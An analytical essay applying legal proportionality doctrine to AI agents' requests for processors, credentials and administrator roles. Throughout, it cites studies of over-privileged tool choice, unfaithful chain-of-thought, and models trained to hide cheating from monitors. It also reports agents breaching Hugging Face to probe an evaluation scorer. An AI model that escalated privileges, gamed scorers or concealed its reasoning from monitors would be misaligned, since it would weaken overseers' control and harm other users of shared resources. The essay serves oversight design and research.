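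These cases are hard to prove, as *When is a State's 'Hidden Agenda' Proven?* discusses, and judges often have to rely on circumstantial evidence. In *Baka v. Hungary* (2016), the president of the Supreme Court lost his post after he criticised the government's reforms. The government said it was protecting the judiciary. As Orcan recounts, the judges looked at the order of events, including how soon the proposal to remove him followed his criticism, and then required the government to disprove the link, which it could not do. An agent's log allows the same kind of inference. A request for a powerful role is easier to explain when a job has stalled than when it has not yet started.

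Purposes can also change while a measure continues. In *Merabishvili v. Georgia* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a former prime minister's detention had begun for a proper purpose, but found that the authorities later used it mainly to get information from him. The Court requires the proper purpose to remain the main one for as long as the restriction lasts. By the same reasoning, an administrator role taken for Friday's computation loses its purpose when the computation ends, even if the agent was sincere about that purpose on Wednesday.

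### How broadly the aim is worded

The Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Moriarity* (2015) shows how much depends on the wording of a law's purpose. Military judges had convicted four members of the armed forces, mostly of offences under the ordinary criminal law. The four argued that the law reached too far because Parliament's purpose covered only offences directly linked to military discipline, efficiency and morale. The Court read the purpose more broadly, as maintaining discipline, efficiency and morale in the forces generally, and upheld the law.

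The judgment deals with overbreadth, a separate rule against laws that restrict liberty beyond their purpose, but its warning applies to any test that compares means with ends. Almost any measure will serve a purpose that is stated very generally. If the statement of purpose nearly repeats the measure, the reviewer has nothing left to compare. Alexi's *What is the legal test for identifying an objective* reproduces a 2018 Ontario judgment that repeats a similar warning from *RJR-MacDonald* (1995) about the *Oakes* test, that an objective stated too broadly may seem more important than it is.

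The Friday example shows the same effect. The table gives three versions of the aim and what each option contributes to it.

| Aim as written | A: 4 allotted processors | B: 8 pool processors | C: 32 rented processors | D: administrator role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Finish by Friday" | 80% chance, nothing acquired | Adds 12 points | Adds 16 points | Adds 17 points, then serves no purpose after Friday |
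| "Finish reliably" | 80% now looks like a shortfall | Helps, but misses a 95% standard | Meets a 95% standard | Meets a 95% standard, then serves no purpose |
| "Be ready for future tasks" | Adds nothing new | Helps only until the pool takes them back | Helps only until the rental ends | Helps for as long as the role lasts |

Under the first wording, B, C and D all help, but a reviewer can object to the part of D that outlasts the deadline. The second wording gives the agent a reason to prefer C or D to B, although nobody has said how much reliability is enough. The third would allow D, because the role's permanence is now its main benefit and no other option provides it. Apart from the missing authorisation, D would then pass the first two stages.

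The opposite mistake is to write the resource into the aim, as in "finish by Friday with administrator access". D then serves the aim by definition.

The principal should fix the wording of the aim when it sets the task, before the agent compares its options. An agent that words the aim afterwards can tailor it to the option it prefers. *Irwin Toy* bars governments from a similar move, inventing a new purpose for an old law. A useful rule would be to accept only aims that someone could eventually declare achieved. "Finish by Friday" qualifies, and so does "finish reliably" once the principal adds a percentage, but "be ready for future tasks" never does. A principal may want spare capacity, but it can decide that separately and set a separate budget for it.

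When an instruction is too vague for this, as many will be, a person or a second model that has not seen the agent's request could write down the aim from the instruction alone. If the agent's version were broader, the reviewer would use the narrower one or ask the principal. But an aim can also be worded too narrowly. "Finish by Friday" omits the requirement that the answer be right, so an agent could meet the deadline by computing less carefully.

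### Aims an agent forms on its own

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cyber-security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour and reasoning. It judged in August that they seemed to have acted mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. No principal had asked them to investigate the scorer.

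Agents cannot avoid forming some aims of their own. For example, an agent that has to finish a computation may set itself the aim of finding idle processors. Such an aim is legitimate only because it serves the one the principal set. A reviewer could ask the agent to write out each step that connects the resource to the task, then check each one.

In the Hugging Face case, the chain might run from access, to knowledge of the scorer, to a higher score. It breaks at the last step because people run evaluations to learn what agents can do, and they learn less from a score that depends on inside knowledge of the scorer. But if the form gave the aim as "get the highest score", every link would hold. The purpose check would then pass an acquisition that defeated the purpose of the evaluation, and only the rule on authorisation would stop it.

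An agent can also form a new aim hours after a person has approved its task, so the reviewer has to check the purpose again at each acquisition. METR could look back at events that were over, while a reviewer would have to make a similar judgment before the agent gained access.

### Whether the resource helps

Suitability is easy to satisfy because even a small contribution to the aim is enough. The Canadian version requires a causal link between the limit and the objective, which judges may accept without scientific proof. In *RJR-MacDonald*, which concerned a ban on tobacco advertising, Justice McLachlin accepted on the basis of reason and logic that advertising increases smoking. She found no such link for the ban on tobacco brand names on other products, because she saw no reason to think that a logo on a cigarette lighter made people smoke.

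Courts also judge suitability largely on what the decision-maker could have known, so an agent that borrowed eight processors on good evidence did nothing wrong if a machine later failed.

For some resources the check is simple. A login either opens the file that the task needs or it does not, and the owner of the file can usually confirm which. Processors are harder, because their benefit depends on how much of the work can run in parallel. If a share p of a computation can be split evenly among n processors, the running time as a fraction of the time on one processor is:

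(1 − p) + p ÷ n

Suppose p, the share of the work that can be split among processors, is 95%. Going from 4 processors to 12 cuts the running time from about 29% to 13% of the single-processor time. If p is 50%, the time falls only from 62.5% to 54%, and real programs may do worse because splitting the work also takes time. The agent can estimate p with the processors it already has by running a small sample on one processor and then on four. If the sample runs 3.5 times as fast on four, p is about 95%, and if it runs 1.6 times as fast, p is about 50%. A reviewer could reasonably refuse to consider a request for more processors until the agent has run this test.

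The agent also needs evidence that extra processors help jobs meet their deadlines, because a faster job can still finish late. Past jobs are a source of this evidence, but they can mislead because agents tend to request extra processors when a job is in trouble. For example, 85 of 100 jobs without extra processors might finish on time, but only 70 of 100 jobs with them. A program that compared the two figures would conclude that extra processors do harm, even though the second group contained the harder jobs.

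Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, examine AI systems that draw conclusions about people, such as a hiring tool that treats a forecast of short employment as a sign of poor diligence. They argue that a proportionality assessment should count a benefit only as far as evidence supports the inference behind it. They also ask whether a measurement captures what it is meant to capture, whether the evidence supports the relationship asserted, and whether the result carries over to the new setting. All three questions apply to an agent's claim that eight more processors will add twelve points to its chance of success.

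Their treatment of uncertainty also transfers well. If the evidence supports only a range of values, they ask whether the proposed action is justified throughout that range. At the suitability stage, the reviewer only needs to check whether the gain stays above zero. An agent that expects to gain between 4 and 20 points passes. One that expects anything from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 20 should run a trial first, especially if the trial takes five minutes. The later stages should then use the range instead of the single figure of 12, because a resource that is certain to help a little may still not help enough to justify acquiring it.

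The reviewer should also adjust the agent's forecasts for its past accuracy. If an agent has made thirty forecasts of gains of about twelve points and the actual gains averaged five, the reviewer should treat its next forecast of twelve as five.

### What a written purpose proves

All of this assumes that the purpose on the form is the agent's real one, and research on language models gives good reason to doubt that. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions with and without a hint in the prompt. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The hint closest to an improper acquisition was a claim that the answer came from unauthorised access to a system. Claude mentioned that hint in 41% of cases and R1 in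 19%.

Written reasoning can still be informative. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) found that models had much more trouble hiding their reasoning when the task was too hard to do without writing out the steps. But an agent can decide to take a resource without writing a purpose line, then fill in any purpose afterward.

*Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought* (2026) suggests that a model's reasoning is a better source than a form it fills in. The study tested whether models could follow instructions about wording, such as avoiding a particular word, in their reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 managed this 2.7% of the time in its reasoning and 61.9% of the time in its final answer. A form is a final answer, so a model can shape it more easily than its reasoning. The wallet model fits this pattern, since its reasoning revealed more about the tokens than its report did.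 Newer models may be better at controlling their reasoning.

Organisations could also spoil this evidence through training. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI had one model monitor another's reasoning on coding tasks, and it caught 95% of the cheating, against 60% when it saw only the actions. When the researchers trained the monitored model to avoid reasoning that looked bad, it learned to keep cheating without mentioning it. A company that trained its agents on which stated purposes got approved would probably teach them to write those purposes.

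An agent's written statement of its aim is poor evidence of its actual aim, although an admission deserves more weight than a denial, since an agent has little to gain from inventing a bad motive. The statement is more useful as a commitment. If it says that the processors are for Friday's computation, a program can check on Friday what ran on them.

### Tests that would settle it

The effect of the aim's wording is the easiest thing to test. Researchers could take a few hundred real requests and have several people write the aim of each from the original instruction, without seeing what the agent asked for. If the same request passed under one person's wording and failed under another's, the result of the first stage would depend on who wrote the aim. Researchers could also mix in aims with no end point, like the one that allowed D, and count how many a reviewing program accepted.

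Checks for hidden aims are harder to test, because the tester has to know the real aim. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth failed; it could only send the model prompts and read its replies, without access to its internal workings or training data. A company that rents its agent's model from a developer usually has the same limited access.

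Such a company can still test the agent's aim by changing its situation. Mukundan and colleagues observe that when two explanations predict the same observations, more of the same observations cannot show which is true. Until Friday, an agent that wants the administrator role for the job behaves just like one that wants the role itself. The company could give the agent plenty of processors from the start and see whether it still asks for the role. If it does, it wants the role for something other than speed. This test would not catch a model that recognised it and behaved well while it lasted.

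A lottery would deal with the problem of hard jobs when testing suitability. When the shared pool can serve only some of the qualifying agents, the scheduler could choose among them at random and compare the results. Confirming that eight extra processors raise success from 80% to 92% would take about 130 jobs with them and 130 without, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A busy company could collect that many in a few weeks. Telling B's 92% from C's 96% would take about 550 jobs for each option, and telling C's 96% from D's 97% would take about 5,300 for each. An agent that preferred D, the administrator role, for its extra percentage point would therefore be relying on a difference that hardly any organisation could confirm.

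## Can a machine tell whether a smaller acquisition would do?

Even if eight more processors would help, four more might have been enough. That comparison belongs to the necessity stage, which looks the best suited of the four stages to software, since a program can list the options, estimate each one's chance of success and search for a milder one that works as well. The difficulty is the requirement that the milder option work "equally well", which several courts have had to loosen to make the stage useful.

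### The strict reading

Write I(x) for the intrusion that an option causes and E(x) for its chance of achieving the aim. On the strict reading, option x fails if the agent could take some other option y for which:

I(y) < I(x) and E(y) ≥ E(x)

Suppose for now that each option in the Friday example intrudes more than the one before it. The only milder alternative to the eight pool processors (B, 92%) is to use the four processors the agent already holds (A, 80%), which is less likely to succeed. The 32 rented processors (C, 96%) have two milder alternatives and the administrator role (D, 97%) has three, but each is less likely to succeed than the option it would replace. So all three acquisitions pass.

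Strict necessity also permits every acquisition when more resources always raise the odds of success, even slightly, because any milder option is then less likely to succeed. An agent could request every machine in the building and pass the test even if the last one raised its chance of success by only a hundredth of a percentage point. The test rules out an extra resource only when it adds nothing, such as an administrator login when a read-only login opens the same file. It therefore only removes waste, as the Pareto reading implies.

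*Necessity and proportionality* (Bilchitz, 2014) makes this complaint about constitutional courts. Barak accepts an alternative as equal only if nothing changes except the burden on the right, so a milder measure that costs the state a little more does not qualify. Bilchitz replies that hardly any alternative could meet that standard, so balancing would decide nearly every case. He thinks even the German judgment on puffed-rice sweets does not meet it. A ban prevents every mistaken purchase, while a label helps only the shoppers who read it, so the judges who preferred a label must have accepted slightly less protection than the ban gave.

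He also describes the opposite danger, that requiring the very mildest option that does the job would rule out almost any measure. Justice Blackmun of the US Supreme Court remarked in 1979 that only an unimaginative judge could fail to think of something a little less drastic. A program could always find a milder alternative. If a job needs a role until five o'clock on Friday, a role that expires at six fails the test, and so does one that covers one folder too many. An agent would have to trim every request to the minimum it expects to need, and a small underestimate would leave the job unfinished.

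### How judges have loosened the condition

Canada's Supreme Court relaxed the wording in *Alberta v. Hutterian Brethren of Wilson Colony* (2009). Alberta required a photograph on every driving licence and stored the pictures in a database so that software could catch people applying under false names. Colony members believed the Second Commandment forbade photographs of them. They proposed licences without a photograph, marked as invalid for identification.

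Chief Justice McLachlin wrote that an alternative need not satisfy the government's objective to exactly the same extent, and that judges should ask whether a less drastic means would achieve it "in a real and substantial manner". The colony still lost, four votes to three. The majority thought that licences without photographs would significantly compromise the province's aim, because a person missing from the database could get a second licence under another name. Justice Abella, dissenting, pointed out that more than 700,000 Albertans had no licence and were therefore already missing from the database.

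Under the Canadian wording, an agent must consider any milder option with a real and substantial chance of success, even if a larger acquisition would do better. The majority rejected the three dissenters' view that the colony's proposal met that description, so an organisation needs to define the phrase with a number rather than leave each reviewer to interpret it.

Bilchitz adopts the Canadian wording and adds a comparison between what an alternative gains for rights and what it loses in effectiveness. His example is *Beit Sourik* (2004), in which Palestinian villagers challenged the route of Israel's separation barrier. They proposed other routes that would do them less harm, and the military answered that those routes gave Israelis less security. Because the alternatives were not equally effective, the Israeli Supreme Court held that the military's route passed the necessity test, then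 struck much of it down at the balancing stage. Bilchitz would have decided the case at necessity, because an alternative still protected Israelis in a real and substantial way, and the gain for the villagers' rights could make up for the small loss of security.

An agent following Bilchitz would keep every milder option that has some minimum chance of success, then ask whether the larger option's extra success justifies its extra intrusion. C clearly fails against B, while D against B is still close, as it was in the money calculation. Bilchitz admits that this puts some balancing into the necessity stage and argues that no sensible version of the stage can avoid it. Grimm, the former German judge, objects to the same practice in Canada. He fears that judges deceive themselves when they make value judgments at a stage that looks neutral, and that results become harder to predict. His objection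 is stronger for agents, because a supervisor who reads "failed at necessity" will expect a factual finding about alternatives.

Trade law instead asks whether a milder measure that reaches the state's chosen level of protection was "reasonably available". In *Korea – Beef* (2000), Korea made shops choose between selling domestic and imported beef, to stop sellers passing off imported beef as Korean. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body noted that Korea used inspections and fines against similar frauds, and saw no adequate reason why those would not work for beef. In *EC – Asbestos* (2001), Canada suggested that France could control the use of asbestos instead of banning it. The Appellate Body disagreed because France had chosen to stop the risk altogether, and controlled use would let some of it continue.

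For an agent, the corresponding rule is that the principal sets the level of success and the agent must take the mildest available option that reaches it. *Korea – Beef* also suggests a practical check. If agents on similar jobs have managed with the shared pool, an agent that wants the company card has to explain why its job is different.

### Which alternatives the agent has to consider

All these rules depend on a list of options, and an agent that wants a powerful role can leave out those that weaken its case. In the *US – Gambling* dispute (2005), the Appellate Body excluded merely theoretical alternatives, such as those a state cannot carry out or could carry out only at prohibitive cost. This limit is sensible, but it can be used as an excuse. In *S v Williams* (1995), which Bilchitz discusses, South Africa defended the whipping of young offenders partly by arguing that it lacked the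 staff and buildings for other punishments. The Constitutional Court looked at the available resources, pointed to community service and correctional supervision, and held that the state should provide what the constitution's values required.

An agent's claim that the pool is full deserves similar treatment. The reviewer can read the queue, and if the pool is full only because the agent has eleven jobs of its own in it, the claim fails. The reviewer also need not wait for the agent to suggest alternatives. Kremnitzer and Sulitzeanu-Kenan observe that the professional habit of comparing several distinct alternatives serves the necessity test, and a form could make the habit compulsory by printing a standard set:

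- the resources the agent already holds, used for longer
- a smaller amount of the same resource
- the same access with an expiry date or a narrower scope
- the shared pool, or any other source with a request procedure
- a question to the principal about whether Monday would do

A later deadline changes the aim, so the agent cannot choose one by itself, but it can ask for one. If the deadline can move, the agent may not need any of the acquisitions on the list.

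### Choosing a sufficiency threshold

The Canadian and trade-law rules both come down to a sufficiency threshold, written here as τ. Software can apply it by capping every chance of success at τ and then running the strict test on the capped figures:

I(y) < I(x) and min(E(y), τ) ≥ min(E(x), τ)

With τ at 90%, the figures for A, B, C and D become 80, 90, 90 and 90. B passes because A still falls short. C and D fail because B now matches them and is milder. The table shows the results for other thresholds, still assuming that each option intrudes more than the one before it.

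| Threshold | Acquisitions that pass | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | None | The agent's own processors already reach it |
| 90% | B | B matches C and D once the figures are capped |
| 95% | B and C | C matches D; B causes less intrusion but misses the threshold |
| 97% or more | B, C and D | No figure is capped, so the strict reading returns |

The outcome depends almost entirely on the threshold. Raising it from 92% to 93% lets C through, although C's extra cost far exceeds its extra value to the principal. A threshold chosen in haste or copied from another task would make the stage arbitrary.

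A fixed threshold avoids a problem with using a tolerance, which might seem simpler. Suppose the reviewer treats options within five points of each other as equal. C and D then fail against B, while B survives because A is twelve points behind. But if the pool also offers smaller allotments that give 84% and 88%, B fails against the 88% option, which fails against the 84% option, which fails against A. The agent ends up with its original four processors and an 80% chance, even though each step lowered the chance by only four points.

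The agent should not choose the threshold, since one that wanted the administrator role could justify it by setting the threshold at 97%. The principal should choose the threshold and the wording of the aim when setting the task. The threshold should depend on how bad failure would be. A 90% chance of success is plenty for a weekly report that can run again on Monday, but far too low for a hospital's backup.

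The principal should not have complete freedom to set the threshold either, because other people bear some of the harm. In trade law, a state that accepts no risk at all can keep almost any ban that works, as France did. A principal with the same freedom could set a 99.9% threshold for every task and let its agents use up the shared machines. Whoever runs those machines could cap the threshold for each class of task. McLachlin took a similar view of governments, writing that the deference owed to their choice of objective is "not blind or absolute".

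Estimates near the threshold are also easy to manipulate. An agent that prefers C can put B's chance of success at 89% instead of 92%, and B no longer counts as equally effective. A reviewer would need several hundred finished jobs to show that the lower figure was wrong. It would be safer to take the estimates for standard options from the pool's own records and let the agent supply only facts about the job, such as its size and deadline.

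### When neither option is clearly milder

The options do not quite line up from least to most intrusive, although the examples so far assumed that they did. C is less intrusive than D for colleagues and for control over the agent, but D is less intrusive for the principal's budget. Both meet a 95% threshold, so the formula rules out neither until somebody ranks the two harms.

B and D have the same problem, though less obviously, because B costs $400 and D is free. Almost everyone would call B milder, but a program that required an option to be milder in every respect would not, so D would pass at 90% after all.

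One remedy is to rank the kinds of harm. Lasting control over systems could be the worst, followed by harm to people outside the task, then spending the principal's money. This ranking makes C milder than D, but followed literally it also makes C milder than B, because B might delay a colleague by a few minutes and C delays nobody. The agent would then have to spend $3,000 to spare somebody a short wait. Consent resolves this case because the pool's operator is entitled to decide for its users, and if the operator grants the request, the short wait no longer counts as an intrusion. Nobody has given comparable consent for D.

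If the only harm is that an acquisition costs the principal money, the agent can ask the principal. A few real ties remain, such as the choice between viewing one customer's complete file and viewing the names of a thousand customers. A ranking written in advance will seldom settle these, so a person should decide.

### Agents choosing between tools that all work

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on something close to the strict formula. It calls an agent's choice of tool over-privileged if a less powerful tool would also do the job and the agent has not yet ruled it out. Its benchmark, ToolPrivBench, published in June 2026, has 544 scenarios in fields such as databases, health care and government. Each scenario has a task and six simulated tools, three ordinary and three with wider powers. Any of the six can finish the task alone.

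The first call to each ordinary tool returns a temporary error, such as a service being down, and a second call succeeds. The powerful tools work on the first call. An agent has five turns and counts as over-privileged if it uses a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones.

Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The worst was Qwen3-8B, a small open model, at 64.9%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. In one case, a user asked an agent to enrol a student in a biology course. The ordinary enrolment tool returned a message that it was temporarily unreachable, with an instruction to retry. The agent went straight to an administrative tool that bypassed the school's checks, although it could have retried the call or used either of two other ordinary routes.

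Tool failures appear to drive much of the use of powerful tools. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only 5 scenarios, but turned to one after trying one ordinary tool in 13 more, and after trying two in another 35. Since every ordinary tool fails once by design, the published rates already include the effect of failure. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) used the same scenarios in a separate experiment and added runs in which nothing failed. In those runs, Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in 8.1% of scenarios, compared with 56.6% when the first calls failed. For the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, the figures were 6.1% and 63.4%. The comparison covered only three small models, and the rate for the third, Llama-3.1-8B, hardly changed.

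ToolPrivBench leaves out the hardest part of the necessity stage, which is working out whether a milder tool would do the job as well as a stronger one. Yang and colleagues made sure that every tool would suffice. Two language models judged each tool from its description, and human reviewers then discarded doubtful scenarios. The agent therefore never has to choose between, say, a milder tool that works 92% of the time and a stronger one that works 97% of the time. A low score is evidence that the agent prefers the milder of two equally effective tools, but it is little evidence of whether the agent could work out for itself that they are equally effective.

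A temporary error can force an agent to call an ordinary tool twice, which takes an extra turn. On Barak's reading, an agent that escalated after such an error could therefore claim to have passed strict necessity. Yang and colleagues in effect apply a looser standard, under which a tool is adequate if it finishes the job within the allowed turns. That standard is better for most office work, but it would be wrong for a task where a two-minute delay matters.

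General safety training did little to improve tool choice. Yang and colleagues trained two small models to refuse harmful requests. Qwen2.5-7B's score for harmful behaviour on a separate test fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed directly at tool choice worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's over-privileged choices to 27.0%. The reward was 1 for finishing with ordinary tools, 0.3 for using a powerful tool after trying every ordinary one, and −1 for using it earlier. An agent could therefore still earn 0.3 by trying each ordinary tool once and then using a powerful one, even though a second call to any ordinary tool would have worked.

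### Telling the agent how powerful each tool is

A planner may pick the stronger tool because nobody has told it which tool is stronger. Parkinson and colleagues tested this in October 2026 by running all 544 scenarios on eight models. In some runs, they added a note to each tool's description giving its class (read, write or administer) and a privilege cost from 1 to 10. In others, they instructed the model to use the least powerful tool that would do and to retry at the same level after a failure, or they gave it both the notes and the instruction. The models could ignore the notes and the instruction.

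The table gives results for the five larger models. "Early escalation" means using a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones, and "safe completion" means finishing without any powerful tool.

| Model | Early escalation: no help | With notes | With both | Safe completion: no help | With notes | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 19.1% | 2.9% | 18.8% | 21.5% | 51.1% |
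| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 5.7% | 0.9% | 3.9% | 5.7% | 30.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 5.5% | 1.7% | 5.5% | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 50.9% | 52.4% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 0.9% | 11.9% | 14.7% | 20.0% |

The notes alone cut early escalation by half or more on four of these models, but on most of the models that escalated often, they mainly delayed escalation. In one scenario, Qwen3.5-397B had to publish an article. Without help, it tried one ordinary tool, got an error and switched to a powerful one. With the notes, it tried all three ordinary tools, got an error from each and switched to the same powerful one. With the notes and the instruction, it retried its first call, and the retry worked.

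ToolPrivBench's main measure leaves out such late escalations, which are common. Without help, Kimi K2.5 escalated early in 18.0% of scenarios but used a powerful tool at some point in 87.3%. An agent that has tried every milder tool once appears to have met the necessity test, yet in these scenarios a milder tool would have worked on the next call. A reviewer should therefore check why each alternative failed. An error such as "cannot edit this record" is a reason to ask for a more powerful tool, but if the tool was "temporarily unavailable", the agent should wait.

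Other runs in the experiment suggest that the content of the notes matters. When Parkinson and colleagues replaced them with each tool's typical response time, early escalation did not fall significantly for any model, and for DeepSeek-v3.2 it rose to 30.7%. Replacing 30% of the privilege costs with random numbers kept most of the benefit for two small models, in a subset of 100 scenarios. The benefit may therefore survive honest mistakes in the labels, but a model can also follow a wrong label, so someone other than the tool's supplier needs to provide them.

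GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had higher rates of safe completion with the instruction alone (68.9% and 30.0%) than with the notes and instruction together. Claude's rates are low because it usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the failure. The measure counts that as an unfinished task, but a supervisor may well prefer it to the agent using a master password to finish.

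The labels also give some evidence on whether software can rank options by intrusion. Claude Sonnet 5.5 drafted them for 3,264 tools without seeing which were ordinary and which were powerful, and one of the researchers checked a sample and clarified the scoring rules. An independent person who scored 150 tools agreed with the labels on class 82% of the time and came within two points on the numerical score 88% of the time. In every scenario, the scores separated the ordinary tools from the powerful ones. Ranking access rights on one scale therefore seems feasible. However, the scale does not account for the $3,000 bill in option C and would not decide between C and D.

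### Privilege as a cost in the agent's plan

A label helps an agent choose between tools at one moment. Parkinson and colleagues propose priced, temporary access with a budget formula that limits cumulative use, and they want the planner to see how charges change as the task proceeds. The system that issues credentials would show the agent how much each tool would add to its current charge and how much its unused permissions are adding. The agent could return a permission early to stop the charge for it, and if the system refused a request, it would list any alternative with a lower charge.

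In one worked example, an agent has to repair a failing software build. It first borrows permission to read the code, at a charge of 1.5 units a minute, and finds the fault in six minutes. It then adds permission to write, which raises the charge to 14 units a minute, makes the repair in another six minutes and returns both permissions. The total charge is 93 units. If it had borrowed both permissions for 20 minutes at the start, the charge would have been 240 units and it could have changed the code for more than three times as long.

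The one-shot formula misses this version of necessity. Both plans use the same permission, but under the milder one the agent requests it only after it knows the permission is needed, and holds it for less time. In the Friday example, the agent could request the eight pool processors on Wednesday for the part of the job that can run in parallel and return them that evening.

These figures, like those in the simulated attack, only illustrate the design. Its central open question is whether planners would respond to the charges. The experiment with notes partly answers this, since most models responded to a visible cost. But it did not combine the costs with a budget that runs out, which would give the agent a reason to take them into account.

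### What happens when people ask about necessity

Parkinson and colleagues told their models to use the minimum permission needed, which is close to a necessity question. An experiment on people suggests that this question restrains decisions more than asking them to weigh benefit against harm. *Necessity or balancing* (Steiner, Netzer and Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2022) tested which stage of proportionality protects rights better, which scholars had argued about without data.

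The Israel Democracy Institute summarises three studies on proportionality. The first two had 440 and 474 participants who knew nothing of the doctrine. Some read an explanation of it in terms of necessity, balancing, both, or suitability, and others read no explanation. They all then rated how strongly the doctrine protects rights. Those who read about necessity gave the highest ratings, while those who read about balancing gave ratings no higher than those who read about suitability.

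In the third study, 322 practising lawyers and law students each read a proposal to change a law to favour public safety over suspects' due process rights. They applied either the necessity test or the balancing test, then decided whether to approve the proposal. Those who applied the necessity test rejected it more often. The Institute's summary gives the direction of the difference but not its size. If the two groups were equal in size, each had about 160 people, and a gap much smaller than ten percentage points would have been hard to tell from chance.

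The result supports putting the necessity question to human reviewers of agents' requests, because they too are people deciding whether to approve a restriction for a useful purpose. It is weaker evidence about models. In the Friday example, a program running the strict formula would approve C and D, because neither has a milder alternative that is equally effective. Lawyers who hear "is there a less restrictive way?" probably think of an alternative that is nearly as good and reject the proposal on that basis, as the Canadian wording allows. If so, the protection came from their loose reading of "equally effective", and a program would need a threshold for how much less effective an alternative can be in order to reproduce it.

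More rejections do not necessarily mean better decisions, because a necessity question could also lead reviewers to refuse processors that a job needs. Steiner and colleagues measured how far people protected rights, not how good their decisions were.

Researchers could test this directly on models by running ToolPrivBench's scenarios with the existing least-privilege instruction, and again with one that tells the agent to weigh each tool's benefit against its possible harm. They would need to add scenarios in which only the powerful tool works, so that an agent that always refuses does not look prudent. They could also add scenarios in which the milder tool works nine times in ten, and state the required success rate in only half of them.

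## Does weighing costs against benefits give consistent answers?

If an acquisition passes the necessity stage, no milder option works well enough, so the reviewer has to decide whether the gain is worth the harm. Suppose that in the Friday example only the administrator role (D) met the principal's threshold, and someone entitled to authorise it was willing to do so. The reviewer would still have to weigh a better chance of finishing on time against stopping other teams' jobs and granting a role that outlasts the task. Two careful reviewers could agree on every fact and still give opposite answers. Critics of balancing say this happens because there is no common scale for comparing the gain with the harm.

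### The objection that nothing measures both sides

In 1988, US Supreme Court Justice Antonin Scalia complained that weighing a state's interests against interstate trade was like asking whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. Philosophers call two values incommensurable if no single unit measures both.

Stavros Tsakyrakis, in *Proportionality: An Assault on Human Rights?* (2009), objects that the language of weights makes a moral dispute look like a measurement, so judges can skip the moral argument that ought to justify the result. A reviewer who enters "intrusion: 2" on an agent's form can skip it in much the same way. Grégoire Webber's *The Negotiable Constitution* (2009) focuses more on who decides. If reason does not rank the options, somebody has to choose, and Webber thinks that in a democracy the choice belongs largely to the legislature. For an agent, the nearest equivalent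 to the legislature's choice is the principal's ranking of its own interests.

Francisco Urbina's *A Critique of Proportionality and Balancing* (2017) poses a dilemma for defenders of the test. If they mean that a measure should satisfy rights and interests to the greatest total extent, they need a common scale for comparing them, and he denies that one exists. If they mean only that judges should reason morally about everything relevant, the test gives judges very little guidance. Designers of AI agents face both difficulties. Alexy's weight formula needs numbers for things that nobody has measured, while an open-ended question such as "Is it worth it?" lets the agent write anything.

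Timothy Endicott reaches a milder conclusion from a similar premise. In *Proportionality and Incommensurability* (2014), he accepts that rights cases often involve conflicts between incommensurable interests, but thinks judges can still be justified in deciding them because a community may need somebody to settle a question even when no answer is uniquely right. On that view, a decision that nobody can prove correct should at least be made by someone with the authority to make it, and an agent that wants the resource has a weak claim to that authority.

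### Comparing without a common unit

Defenders of balancing reply that people often compare things without a common unit. For example, a reviewer can see that restoring a hospital's patient records matters more than avoiding a short delay to a colleague's print job. Afonso da Silva made this reply in *Comparing the Incommensurable* (2011) to defend balancing by constitutional courts.

The hard cases lie between such extremes. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), the philosopher Ruth Chang asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was the more creative artist. Most people cannot say. Yet Mozart was plainly more creative than a very bad painter, and if that painter improved in small steps until he matched Michelangelo, no single step would seem enough to make him impossible to compare with Mozart. So Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable. But they are not equal, because a slightly more creative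 Mozart would still not clearly be more creative than Michelangelo. Chang concludes that two things can be "on a par", a relation distinct from better, worse and equal.

A manager could be in this position when choosing between a resource that costs more and one that is more intrusive. Suppose the manager cannot decide between the eight pool processors (B) at $400 and a week's free access to another team's stored results. If the two options were exactly equal, cutting the price of the processors by $20 would make them the better choice, but the manager would probably still be undecided. A sceptic would say the manager is undecided only because they lack facts about the other team's data. John Broome, another philosopher, attributes cases like this to vagueness in the word "better".

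The weight formula handles such a case badly whichever explanation is right. It counts only a ratio of exactly 1 as a tie, so the smallest extra gain breaks the tie. A program would do better to treat a range of ratios as ties, say those between 1/2 and 2, and to refuse or ask a person whenever a request's ratio falls in that range.

Parity also lets an agent end up in a worse position through swaps that each look acceptable. Suppose it swaps the $400 processors for the stored results, since the two are on a par. It then swaps the results for the same processors at $450, because the extra $50 is too little to make the processors worse than the results. Both swaps pass the test, but the principal pays $50 more for what the agent started with. A program can prevent this by recording every option the agent has given up and refusing any option that is plainly worse than one of them.

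### Which acquisitions the objection affects

How much of this matters depends on what the agent wants to take.

| Acquisition | What the reviewer compares | Common measure |
|---|---|---|
| 32 processors on the company card | The principal's money with the principal's money | Yes, dollars |
| 8 pool processors on a busy day | One team's delay with another team's deadline | Roughly, through an internal price or hours lost |
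| Access to customer records | Outsiders' privacy with the success of the task | None that both sides would accept |
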